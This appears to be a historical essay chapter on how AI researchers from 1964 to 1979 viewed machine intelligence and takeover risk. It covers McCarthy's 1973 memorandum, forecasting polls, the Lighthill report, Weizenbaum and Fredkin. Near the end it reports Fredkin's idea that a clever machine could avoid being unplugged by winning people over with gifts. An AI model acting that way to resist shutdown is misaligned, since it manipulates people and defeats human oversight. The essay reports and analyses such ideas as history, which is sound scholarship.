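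In his sixth point, McCarthy called the effect of AI on human motivation "the largest unknown". He treated it as part of the larger question of what people would want to do once they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover and whether humanity would want to occupy the whole galaxy. He also considered the suggestion that scientists should not use AI to make discoveries, just as mountaineers do not consider landing on the summit by helicopter. He answered that if science was to become a game, "better later than sooner", because humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help.

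According to Boden, McCarthy thought it too soon to speculate, but in the letter he speculated a good deal and objected instead to making policy. He thought that developments based on existing knowledge would have less social effect than home computer terminals and the information systems connected to them, which was a good guess for the next thirty years. At the end he told Michie that he was "somewhat doubtful" about the meeting and that "We may just waste each other's time."

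### The case for waiting

McCarthy made his fullest case for waiting in a memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, in a file dated 11 May 1973. He wrote it for a meeting, with American government support for AI in mind, particularly from ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Without the "probably" he had used the year before, he wrote that it would ultimately be possible to make artificial intelligences capable of any intellectual task that people can do, and that they would work faster and more reliably and take more information into account.

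McCarthy's confidence came from the general principle that intelligence is a mechanism and that people can understand any mechanism and reproduce it on a computer. He did not base it on recent results, and the evidence had "not changed appreciably in the last twenty years". Someone can hold a belief of this kind however many programs disappoint, but it doesn't help to predict dates, which is consistent with the range of five to 500 years.

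McCarthy wrote that people could prevent AI from getting out of hand if they wanted to. He argued that nobody would gain by producing an uncontrollable machine, even in a conflict, so in this respect AI was less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" would use it successfully. The group in Italy had shared this fear, but in *Robots* McCarthy had already mentioned robots that might conquer the world on somebody's behalf.

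Nobody gains from a machine that nobody can control, so McCarthy's argument rules out deliberate recklessness, but it does not account for haste or mistakes. A government at war might gain a great deal from a machine it had not finished testing. Suppose that two countries are each a year from having a very capable machine, and that making sure it obeys would take another year. Each has a reason to skip the extra year if it expects the other to do so. By skipping it, both would accept some chance of an uncontrollable machine, though neither wants one.

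McCarthy thought that little could or should be done yet, because the technology for keeping AI under control "should be based on increased understanding of the mechanisms of intelligence". This is a better reason for waiting than the hope that the machine will tell us how to control it. Engineers can hardly design a safeguard for a device when they have no idea how it will work. If researchers in 1973 had spent ten years on ways to control programs that prove theorems, and machines had then turned out to learn in some other way, much of the effort would have been useless.

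McCarthy thought such understanding was a long way off. He compared the difficulty of producing high intelligence to that of using DNA to make an artificial animal that had specified properties and bred true. He called progress in the theory of AI "disappointingly slow" and blamed this mainly on wrong or inadequate methods. He wanted researchers to separate what he called epistemological problems (what a machine must know and how to represent it) from heuristic ones (how to find answers efficiently), and to concentrate on the epistemological ones first. He admitted that he had not convinced many of them.

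McCarthy wanted safeguards to follow from a theory of intelligence, but by his own account few people were working on that theory in the way he thought necessary. This is a problem for his argument, because if somebody built a capable machine by another route, the understanding he was waiting for might not arrive in time.

Some precautions also don't depend on how the machine works. Governments could agree on who might build one, or a laboratory could decide in advance who could press the button. Researchers could have done more work on the restrictions McCarthy listed in *Robots*, where he said they had already started.

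McCarthy probably did not write the memorandum to protect his funding. He said at the start that he was describing the field "independent of the problem of support". He then wrote that nobody could define a development programme with a substantial chance of producing high intelligence in a specific time, which was unlikely to persuade an agency to give him money. The more promising work he mentioned was on computer vision, which he thought was probably close to being useful in industry, consumer products such as cars, and the armed forces. He seems to have sincerely believed that the danger could wait, and he had already said so in his letter to Michie before the meeting began.

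## What the opinion polls of 1964 to 1973 found

McCarthy's advice to wait is easier to defend if the danger is far off. Three surveys give some idea of whether other researchers thought it was. In 1964 two forecasters at RAND published forecasts of when a machine would achieve a very high IQ score. A 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists covered both human-level machines and takeover by machines. More than half expected a machine of adult human ability within fifty years, and about half of those who answered the question on takeover thought the risk was more than negligible. In 1973 a team from two Californian laboratories presented a similar survey at a conference.

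### The RAND study of 1964

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked experts what they expected to happen over the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. They divided the experts into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 members returned each one.

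The method, called Delphi, replaces a meeting with written rounds. Gordon and Helmer thought that people in a discussion are swayed by clever talkers, follow the majority, and dislike abandoning an opinion they have given in public. In the first round, the panels suggested possible developments. In the second, each panelist divided 100 per cent among several periods to show how likely a development was to happen in each. Gordon and Helmer used these figures to work out the year by which each panelist gave the development an even chance, then took the median of these years and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the last two rounds, they told each panel how opinion stood, asked dissenters for their reasons, and passed some of those reasons on to everyone else.

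In the second round, the automation panel's list included "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and the science panel's list had an almost identical item. Both lists came largely from suggestions the respondents made in 1963, two years before Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine appeared. At least a few of the people RAND consulted were therefore already familiar with the idea that machines might overtake people.

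The automation panel disagreed widely about this item, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer decided the wording was too vague and replaced it with a machine that "comprehends" standard IQ tests and scores above 150. The median answer was then 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to between 1984 and 2000.

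They used this item to illustrate how clearer wording can bring opinions together, but the new wording also changed the question. The original item was close to Good's first claim, that machines can surpass people at every intellectual activity. The new one was about a machine that scores above 150 on the test. Fewer than one person in a thousand scores that high, so such a machine would beat nearly everybody at the test, but it might be able to do nothing else. The date the panel agreed on was a forecast for this machine, not for the one in the original item.

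The science panel answered the question in its original wording and was much more sceptical. Its consensus was that the event was decades away, if it ever happened. The item appeared in the same short list as telepathy, breeding apes for simple labour, and time travel by long coma. Gordon and Helmer did not ask the panel about it again, so it never considered the narrower question about IQ tests.

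### How firm the 1990 date was

With only 14 or 15 people on a panel, each quarter of the answers comes from three or four people. The date of 1990 therefore reflects the views of a small group after several rounds of hearing one another's opinions, and is weak evidence of what computer scientists in general believed.

Gordon and Helmer also measured how quickly agreement fell as people looked further ahead. On average, if the median date was *x* years away, the middle half of the answers ran from about two thirds of *x* to five thirds of *x* years away. The median date for the IQ machine was 1990, 26 years ahead, which gives a range of about 1981 to 2007. The actual range was 1984 to 2000, so the panel agreed about the machine somewhat more than forecasters in the study usually did about events that far away.

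An even chance is also weaker than a firm expectation. The panels on science, automation and space gave a second year, by which they were 90 per cent confident an event would have happened. It was typically about 1.8 times as far away as the year for an even chance. If the IQ machine followed this pattern, its 90 per cent year would have been about 2011.

Gordon and Helmer listed many of the study's other weaknesses. People joined and left the panels between rounds. The questions covered so much ground that the best-informed answers were mixed with guesses, and volunteers from other panels answered too. The method also encourages agreement. The typical range of answers narrowed to about five eighths of its original width, but mild social pressure may have caused some of this. Respondents with unusual opinions were supposed to have a chance to defend them, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that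 they had not insisted on this enough.

### The dangers that RAND's experts considered

The study could have dealt with the danger from machines as it dealt with the danger of war. Gordon and Helmer asked the war panel for the probability of another major war within ten years, and the median answer was 10 per cent. They collected 42 proposals for making war less likely and had the panel judge how desirable, effective and probable each one was. Finally, they asked each member how much the probability of war would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures that member favoured.

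The automation panel was asked when such a machine would arrive, but not how likely people were to lose control of it or how to prevent that. The panel did consider unemployment, which almost every member thought would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. Of the ten remedies it proposed, the panel rated creating new kinds of jobs and retraining people highest, and a law protecting household and service jobs from automation lowest. Simon and Heilbroner had a similar debate in 1966.

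Gordon and Helmer then drew four warnings from the forecasts, about war, the unequal distribution of food and other resources, the effects of automation on society, and the misuse of biology to alter people. They expected that only "the very ablest people" would be needed to manage the automated economy. Their picture of the year 2000 also included "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but they did not consider whether such machines might manage the economy instead. They listed the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants or slaves among the ideas that had surprised them. Like Simon and Samuel, they seem to have assumed from the start that computers were tools.

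### The poll of 1972

In the *Nature* article of February 1973, Michie reported a poll taken the year before among 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with "intelligence at adult human level". They also estimated when the field would produce significant industrial benefits and contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain research would contribute to the field. Two other questions were about the effect on human culture and the risk of an ultimate takeover of human affairs by intelligent machines.

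Michie printed the estimates as a chart. The answers for adult-level intelligence were roughly as follows.

| Time until adult-level machine intelligence | Date implied | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The shares add up to 101 because of rounding. In total, 59 per cent of respondents expected a human-level machine by 2022, and the median answer fell in the middle group. Good's 1970 forecast of about 1994 was therefore early by the standards of the field, but more than a quarter of respondents gave an answer at least as early.

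Most respondents thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Michie reported the results on the risk of takeover only in words. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Some people probably expected machines to enrich human culture but also saw a substantial risk that they would take over.

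### What the 1972 answers leave out

Michie did not explain how the 67 were chosen or how many people declined to answer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, says on its page *Michie Survey* that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Powell has since found good evidence in the archives that he did. The questionnaire was the same one he had given to participants at his 1972 meeting on the dangers of machine intelligence.

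Participants received the questionnaire on the first and last days of that meeting, so each person answered again after hearing the others, a little like in a Delphi survey. Comparing the two sets of forms would show whether five days of discussion had changed anyone's mind about takeover, but Powell describes the questions and not the answers.

The form's scale ran from five to fifty years, with no choice between twenty and fifty. Someone who expected human-level machines in 2005, 33 years away, had to choose a date either much too early or much too late. The middle group in the table may therefore include people with very different dates in mind. The boundary of the first group is also doubtful, because AI Impacts describes these people as expecting the machine in 20 years but also reports that almost all the respondents expected it to take longer. It seems safest to conclude that hardly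 anyone chose a date much earlier than 1992.

Respondents also gave a single number of years on the form, without a probability. McCarthy thought the wait might be anything from five to five hundred years, which he could not have expressed with one number. Two people who both chose fifty years might have meant different things, one that the machine would probably exist by then and the other that it could not exist sooner.

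The words used for takeover are even harder to interpret, because "negligible" and "substantial" have no fixed meaning and there was apparently no option between them. A respondent who put the risk at 3 per cent might have called it negligible because the number was small, or substantial because a takeover would affect everybody. The word "ultimate" also set no deadline, so a respondent could call the risk substantial while thinking of the twenty-third century.

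Michie admitted there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress and that he could only record samples of opinion. Powell goes further and objects to how much the group relied on forecasts. She compares this to people today using surveys to justify concentrating on extreme risks from advanced AI. Her criticism is fair when a poll is used to decide what matters, but a poll is a reasonable way to find out what researchers believed, and without this one we would know much less about the opinions of those who were not famous.

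### The conference survey of 1973

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence published a longer study the same year. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) surveyed researchers about the future applications of their work. Firschein and Fischler worked at Lockheed's laboratory in Palo Alto. Their colleagues, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum, worked at the Stanford Research Institute, a contract research organization and the home of the robot Shakey.

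Powell finds that their survey closely resembled Michie's and quotes their remark on a "strong mood of optimism". The mood is notable because Lighthill had already submitted his critical report on the field in Britain. But a researcher could be optimistic about applications, expecting useful industrial robots within ten years, and still think that a machine with the abilities of an adult was a century away.

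The 1973 study is also doubtful as separate evidence about human-level machines. According to AI Impacts, it contains a table that appears to present the same data as Michie's chart. If so, both publications report the opinions of the same 67 people on this question and should count as one poll.

### Whether researchers thought the danger was remote

The polls give only limited support to the explanation that researchers ignored the danger because they thought it was remote. In 1972, 42 per cent of respondents thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away, which may be enough to explain why they ignored the danger. But most respondents expected such machines sooner, and more than a quarter expected them within about twenty years, when many mid-career respondents would still be working.

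A scientist who was forty in 1972 would have been ninety in 2022, so he could sincerely expect the machine in fifty years and still think that preparing for it was a job for his students. This explanation is less convincing for the group who chose twenty years, particularly if they also thought the risk of takeover was substantial.

Michie gave the answers to each question separately, so the published results do not show whether the people who feared takeover also thought it was far off. If all 67 people answered both questions and 33 of them thought the risk was more than negligible, then between about 5 and 33 people were worried and expected the machine within fifty years. The lower figure assumes that all of the roughly 28 people who expected the machine to take longer were among the worried, and the higher figure assumes that none of them were.

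The poll shows more clearly that concern about takeover was not rare. Good wrote in 1965 that people seldom raised the problem of control outside science fiction. By 1972, if the poll was at all representative, many researchers thought the risk was substantial when asked. Few of them wrote about it, so published papers are a poor guide to what they privately believed.

The half who answered "negligible" may not all have disagreed with Good either. Some may have thought that machines could never take over, and others that people would take sensible precautions. Gordon and Helmer discussed the similar problem that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. They noted that a forecaster can allow for this by looking for a probability that stays correct once announced. Simon had addressed this problem for election forecasts in 1954.

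For example, suppose that the risk of takeover is 40 per cent if nobody gives a warning, and that precautions reduce it by 6 percentage points for every 10 points of risk that experts announce. If they announce 40 per cent, the precautions cut the real risk to 16 per cent, so their forecast is wrong. If they announce 25 per cent, the precautions remove 15 points and the forecast is exactly right. Two experts who agree about the machines could therefore answer 40 or 25, depending on whether they allow for the precautions. If people responded more strongly to warnings, the second answer could be small enough to call negligible. The 1972 questionnaire did not distinguish between the two cases, whereas RAND had avoided this problem in its questions about war by asking for the probability both with and without preventive measures.

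No question in the RAND study or the 1972 poll covered the intelligence explosion. Respondents estimated when a machine would be as able as an adult or could pass an IQ test, but not how quickly better machines would follow. Someone who expected human-level machines in 1992 and slow improvement afterward had much less reason to hurry than someone who agreed with Good. The polls therefore show whether researchers thought human-level machines were remote, but not whether they expected an intelligence explosion.

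### Comparison with a recent survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a late 2023 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues put similar questions to 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, far more than answered the earlier polls. They asked for probabilities as well as dates, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of the 1972 poll.

| Survey | What the machine would have to do | Date of the middle estimate | Years ahead |
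|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and Helmer, automation panel | Score above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 26 |
| Poll reported by Michie | Show intelligence at adult human level | Between 1992 and 2022 | 20 to 50 |
| Grace and colleagues | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 24 |
| Grace and colleagues | Make every occupation fully automatable | 2116 | 93 |

The last two rows come from the same survey and seem to describe almost the same achievement, yet their dates are 69 years apart. The difference between the 1972 and 2023 results is much smaller, so it may come more from the wording of the questions than from any change in what researchers believed. Opinions also change quickly. The question about tasks gave a date of 2047 in the 2023 survey, but 2060 a year earlier.

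Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rather than asking about "takeover". The median answer was 5 per cent. It was 10 per cent when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced systems, although this is only one way the wider disaster could happen. A respondent in 1972 who thought the risk was 5 per cent could have called it either negligible or substantial, so the two surveys do not show whether researchers have become more worried.

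## Funding cuts and lowered expectations, 1973 to 1979

Michie published his poll in *Nature* in February 1973, just as AI's reputation began to fall. Early that year Britain's Science Research Council published the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which the applied mathematician James Lighthill judged that a general-purpose intelligent program seemed "as remote as ever". British support for AI shrank, and in the United States the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on the field. Many histories call this the first AI winter. The winter probably does not explain researchers' silence about the intelligence explosion, since they had written very little about it while money was plentiful and most of them still ignored it when money returned.

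### What Lighthill argued

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. Brian Flowers, who headed the council, wanted an outsider's opinion because more and more researchers were applying for money. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting people. Agar (2020) found in *What is science for?* that he charged for 39 days' work, and that the council had given him preliminary guidance even though he was meant to be an independent reviewer. Agar also argues that the report reflected Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems.

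Lighthill sorted the field into three groups. Advanced automation aimed to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed characters. Computer studies of the nervous system aimed to explain brains and behaviour. Between these was "building robots", his term for any program or device that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs. Michie had drawn a diagram of almost the same scheme for the council in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge between the two outer groups. Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken the scheme from Michie, directly or indirectly.

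Lighthill found respectable progress in automation and brain research, though less than people had hoped. He thought the robot builders had achieved very little, and without them he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field. After about twenty-five years, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs in English county clubs, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the rules for judging positions. Meanwhile, engineers using conventional methods had built an automatic aircraft landing system that outperformed human pilots.

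Lighthill concluded that programs did well only when somebody had supplied a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem. He applied this even to the work he most admired, a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed in English about blocks on a table. The program responded slowly even on a large computer, and Lighthill expected its method to fail on broader subjects.

Lighthill did not discuss machines that design other machines, but he had encountered views like Good's. Scientists whom he called able and respected had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He did not name them. Good is on his list of about fifty people whose writings or comments he had used. This does not show that the two men discussed the ultraintelligent machine, since Michie complained that leading Americans were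 on the list only because Lighthill had read their work.

Lighthill answered these letters by comparing earlier predictions with what researchers had achieved. He reported a widespread view that highly general systems able to learn and to handle a large store of knowledge would not arrive in the twentieth century, and none did. He refused to consider anything later because he thought such speculation too uncertain to guide research. That was reasonable for a council awarding grants, but it excluded most of McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, which anyone deciding whether to start work on safeguards would have needed to consider.

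### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion, which he saw as an obstacle to any system that has to organise a large store of knowledge for itself. He wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". If the same is true of designing computers, it is a technical reason to doubt Good's third claim, that improvement will run away.

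In chess, for example, if each position allows about 35 moves, a program that examines every line of play must do 1,225 (35 × 35) times as much work to search two moves further, one by each player. A machine 1,000 times faster therefore gains slightly less than two moves. Ten such speedups in a row would make the machine 10^30 times faster, but it would search only about 19 moves further.

Designing computers may involve a similar search. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor 1,000 times faster than itself by searching through possible designs, with 35 options at each step. The successor then looks for another 1,000-fold improvement. If the first machine has used up the easy ideas, the successor has to search further.

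| How much further the successor must search | Work, compared with the first design | Time for the next design |
|---|---|---|
| No further | The same | 9 hours |
| One step, trying everything | 35 times | 13 days |
| Two steps, trying everything | 1,225 times | 15 months |
| Two steps, with a shortcut as good as alpha-beta at its best | 35 times | 13 days |

If each design requires searching two steps further than the last and the machine tries every possibility, the rounds of design take 12 months, 15 months, 18 months and so on, so machines keep improving, but more and more slowly. If each design requires only one more step, the rounds take a year, 13 days and then about 11 hours, which is Good's explosion. With a shortcut like alpha-beta, which lets a chess program skip useless replies, the machine could search two steps further each time and still speed up.

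Nobody knows how quickly designing intelligent machines gets harder, and design is not a game with a fixed number of moves. The example also leaves out the time needed to build each machine. But it shows how much Good's third claim depends on how quickly design gets harder.

### Whether better methods are enough

In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill treated the combinatorial explosion as a recent discovery. He wrote that researchers had known about it from the beginning, and that "heuristic" in the field usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general heuristics for proving theorems.

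In his *Nature* article, Michie called the combinatorial explosion the "natural enemy" of the AI researcher and gave examples of programs that used knowledge to overcome it. A program that interprets drawings of solid objects has to decide what each line represents, such as an edge or a shadow. One kind of junction between lines has about 125,000 combinations of interpretations, of which only about 70 are physically possible. DENDRAL, a program that identified chemical compounds, started with 14,715,813 possible structures for one formula. Applying its theory of chemical stability to one kind of measurement reduced them to 1,284,792, and a further measurement left only one.

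Michie's clearest example was a puzzle of McCarthy's. Someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover them. A program that tries arrangements faces a huge search, which would be hopeless on a board with eighty squares a side. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. This argument is just as short for the larger board.

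The examples show that a good idea can help far more than a faster computer, but in each case a person had the idea. Lighthill argued that heuristics in general came from people, and he called this a serious setback to the more extreme hopes for AI. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex whose reply the council printed with the report, thought this irrelevant because heuristics could have scientific value whoever supplied them. But he conceded that "no solution is in sight" to the problem of making a program create its own heuristics. Michie also wrote that nobody had yet devised a program that could invent the right way of looking at a problem.

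Their concession only slightly weakens the case for funding AI, since researchers could keep supplying ideas while they studied the problem. It weakens Good's third claim much more, because in an intelligence explosion the machines have to find the ideas themselves. The programs of 1973 could not have started an intelligence explosion, however fast engineers made their computers.

A supporter of Good could reply that an ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, better than people at finding such ideas. People design computers without trying every possible design, so the combinatorial explosion cannot make the task impossible. The reply is good, but it moves the difficulty to Good's first claim, that engineers can build such a machine at all. It also does not show that good ideas will keep coming, and if each one is harder to find than the last, the rounds could still get longer.

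### The replies and the televised debate

In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill later claimed that troubles in the Edinburgh department had driven Gregory out. Michie and McCarthy also published replies to the report.

Michie argued that Lighthill had mistaken AI's equipment for its subject, because researchers built robots to test theories, much as aeronautical engineers build wind tunnels. Aerodynamics, he said, connects aircraft design with the study of bird flight, rather than the building of wind tunnels. He thought a theory of intelligence could play the same part in AI, though he admitted that the theory was still primitive.

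McCarthy made a similar argument without the analogy. He thought the main work of AI was to study information and problem solving for their own sake, whether a brain or a machine did the solving. Playing chess, for example, seemed to require looking ahead whether the player was made of neurons or transistors. Lighthill's classification had no place for this work, so Lighthill judged it only by what it contributed to industry and biology. McCarthy accepted that automatic landing did not need AI, but pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a clear runway. He argued that a machine would need AI to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it.

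"Lighthill had his shot at AI and missed," McCarthy wrote, but he did not think this excused the field. He complained that programmers would make a computer do something new and publish the result without explaining how the program worked. He also criticised people who invented a general scheme for intelligence and then predicted what computers would achieve by certain dates. One such scheme was the formalism behind the General Problem Solver, a program by Newell and Simon. He asked inventors of such schemes to express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

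Sutherland similarly called the failure of the wilder forecasts irrelevant to the value of the work, since a handful of scientists could hardly have matched a million years of evolution in twenty-five years. Neither he nor McCarthy defended the forecasts. Lighthill had accused the field of promising too much, and its defenders answered by pointing to what it had done. Raising the ultraintelligent machine at this point would have supported Lighthill's accusation.

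Longuet-Higgins, the chemist who had helped to found the Edinburgh department, agreed with most of Lighthill's report and thought AI was most useful for understanding the human mind. He feared that automation pursued without regard to that purpose would "inflict multiple injuries on human society". He did not describe the injuries, and nothing in his comment suggests that he was thinking of machines taking control.

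### What happened to British research

A history printed with an online copy of Lighthill's report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and the council, lasting almost a decade. The televised debate evidently did not repair the damage. British researchers did not attempt another major programme until after a September 1982 meeting that led to government support for AI under the Alvey scheme. Muehlhauser quotes a history that says Lighthill's report led the government to end support for AI at all but two universities.

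The published report made no costed recommendations and left out all comment on particular British projects. Its influence must have come partly from Lighthill's standing and partly from doubts people already had. Sutherland disagreed with most of it, but even he thought there was little first-class basic research in Britain and that much of the work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. He wanted generous support for the few people capable of doing better, but did not think it worthwhile to spend a large sum, such as a million pounds, all at once.

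American researchers protested in May 1973, when Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute and ten colleagues from four institutions wrote to Flowers, according to Agar. Lighthill never accepted that he had done harm. In 1982 he told the council's chairman that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He was defending his own record, so this is weak evidence that the report helped, but it suggests he thought Michie had been part of the problem.

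### American money and the date of the winter

In the United States, AI depended heavily on ARPA, later renamed DARPA. *From So Simple a Beginning*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, reports that the agency gave AI substantially less funding in the 1970s than in the 1960s. One reason was the Mansfield Amendment, which required the agency to fund research tied to military missions rather than more basic work. McCarthy wrote in May 1973 that nobody could define a programme with a substantial chance of producing high intelligence by a given time. A project with such uncertain prospects would be very hard to justify under the amendment.

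Histories of AI differ on whether these cuts amounted to an AI winter. Muehlhauser compares several, including a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a history by Nilsson, who was looking back on his own career.

| Account | What changed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | The American government stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report | From 1966 |
| Russell and Norvig | Money for neural networks almost disappeared after a critical book by Minsky and Papert | From 1969 |
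| Several histories | DARPA cut its spending and Lighthill's report appeared | About 1973 |
| Nilsson | "Boomtimes" began | About 1975 |

Nilsson agreed that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill's report made basic research harder, but he thought the promise of useful applications kept up overall funding from government and industry. The accounts are compatible, because a researcher trying to build a generally intelligent machine could lose his grant in the same year that a colleague won one for a program that diagnosed diseases.

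The funding cut that most directly affected Good's plan came before 1973. He had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, but little funding remained for such networks by the early 1970s. Russell and Norvig attribute this decline to a book co-written by Minsky, who had described runaway self-improvement in 1966.

Researchers' moods did not closely follow these dates either. Danny Hillis, later a computer designer, remembered "explosive growth" at MIT's AI laboratory when he arrived at MIT as a student in 1974. When he joined the laboratory as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder because methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger tasks, much the same difficulty Lighthill had described.

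The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability", and so close to "crackpottery". Many of its critics, he wrote, thought it had already crossed over. His word "always" suggests that the embarrassment predated the funding cuts. AI researchers also had reason to worry about looking foolish in the 1960s, but some made very bold forecasts anyway.

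### Weizenbaum's book

Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1972 paper Michie had put on the reading list for Lake Como, published *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976. While Lighthill had attacked the field for achieving too little, Weizenbaum asked what people ought not to hand over to machines, regardless of what the machines could do. Powell writes that Weizenbaum condemned researchers for failing to question their effect on humanity, and called them the "artificial intelligentsia".

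His question does not depend on how capable machines become. Gregory had made a similar point about machine judges in 1971. Even if a computer sentenced criminals more consistently than any judge, people could object that a defendant deserves to be judged by another person. Almost everything in Good's argument, by contrast, depends on what machines can do.

A society that took Weizenbaum's advice would gain some protection against losing control, because people would be less likely to depend on machines for important decisions. But a machine that only gave advice could still influence the people making the decisions, as Good had pointed out in 1970. Weizenbaum's advice would also have to persuade everyone, because a government that kept its computers out of military planning might worry about a rival that did not.

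AI researchers reviewed the book harshly, and Powell describes their reviews as defences of the discipline. The newsletter of SIGART, an association of AI researchers, printed contributions by McCarthy, Benjamin Kuipers and Weizenbaum in 1976, and Michie wrote a review in the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*. McCarthy had reason to resist forbidding some uses of computers. He had told Michie in 1972 that humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help.

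Michie accused Weizenbaum of demagogy, but at the time he was himself trying to arrange another meeting about the dangers. Powell points out that both men worried about programs that nobody understood, the side effects of computers, and what computers would do to people's image of themselves. Michie thought research and public debate could deal with these problems, while Weizenbaum thought people also had to refuse some uses of computers outright.

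In the argument over the book, Weizenbaum could make his case about existing computers and his critics could defend the field by pointing to its benefits, so neither side had to take a position on the intelligence explosion.

### Whether the winter silenced the argument

There was hardly any discussion before 1973 for the funding cuts to silence. Minsky's 1966 passage was short and did not mention Good. McCarthy gave his reasons in a private letter, and Simon wrote about jobs and income. In 1972, a month before the date on Lighthill's report, Michie's group discussed several dangers but concluded that it was too early to act.

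Michie and McCarthy also kept discussing the danger while their field was under attack. Michie's article in *Nature* appeared on 23 February 1973, one day after he published a piece in *New Scientist* that Agar lists among Michie's responses to Lighthill. The *Nature* article's bibliography begins with Lighthill's survey, which was then awaiting publication. Michie evidently knew that his readers might soon doubt the field, yet he told them that about half the researchers who answered his question thought the risk of takeover was more than negligible. McCarthy's memorandum, which argued that people could keep AI under control if they wanted to, came only weeks before the televised debate.

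The winter may have had more effect on forecasts. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, and he knew of no further survey asking them for dates until 2005. He attributed the change partly to the failure of the early forecasts. Researchers had seen the predicted dates pass and their methods break down on larger problems, so they had good reason to become cautious even if their grants were secure.

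The recovery in funding is a better test of whether researchers had stopped talking about human-level machines mainly because they were short of money. If so, they should have started again when the money returned. By the early 1980s companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge about one subject. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of those years was about these commercially useful programs, not human-level machines. Researchers were spending the new money on narrow tasks, where knowledge supplied by people could limit the combinatorial explosion.

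A few people returned to the question of machines more intelligent than people before that money arrived. By 1979, Edward Fredkin of MIT and the roboticist Hans Moravec were discussing it in bolder terms than most of the pioneers had used in the 1960s.

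## How the argument returned, 1979 to 2026

Between 1976 and 1985 Edward Fredkin, Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Minsky, all working in or near AI, restated parts of the argument that machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed people. Few of their colleagues took it up. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought it to a wider public, and members of a private mailing list developed it during the 1990s. By 2005 an American institute was devoted to the argument, and another institute, at Oxford, worked on it among other subjects. Both concentrated on the claim the pioneers had covered most briefly, that people keep control only if the machine is docile.

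### Fredkin and his colleagues

Pamela McCorduck recorded Fredkin's views in her history of AI, *Machines Who Think* (1979). He expected that once artificial intelligences began to get smart, they would become "very smart very fast", covering in hours what had taken human societies tens of thousands of years. He imagined a visitor asking two machines, Sam and George, what they were talking about. Before the visitor finished the question, Sam would probably have said more to George than all the people who ever lived had said.

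Fredkin doubted that anyone could keep such a machine obedient, much as Wiener had written about clever slaves in 1960. He also rejected McCarthy's plan to ask the machine what to do, because it "presumes the good guys have it first". Nor did he trust unplugging the machine as a safeguard, since a clever machine could make people unwilling to do it with a few gifts, such as the cure for a disease. In Good's 1970 version, the machine had won over only its operators.

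Fredkin's most original point was about cost. Good had thought in 1965 that even 100 million pounds would be hard to raise. Fredkin said that a five-dollar machine was now better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier, and that a newspaper boy would one day be able to afford the hardware for AI. He argued that governments could not license computers, so if responsible researchers gave up the work, as he thought Weizenbaum wanted, someone else would do it in private, and only another artificial intelligence could find that person. He admitted that people would then depend for protection on the same kind of machine they needed protection from. Fredkin was right about the price of computers, but a lone inventor would also need the program.

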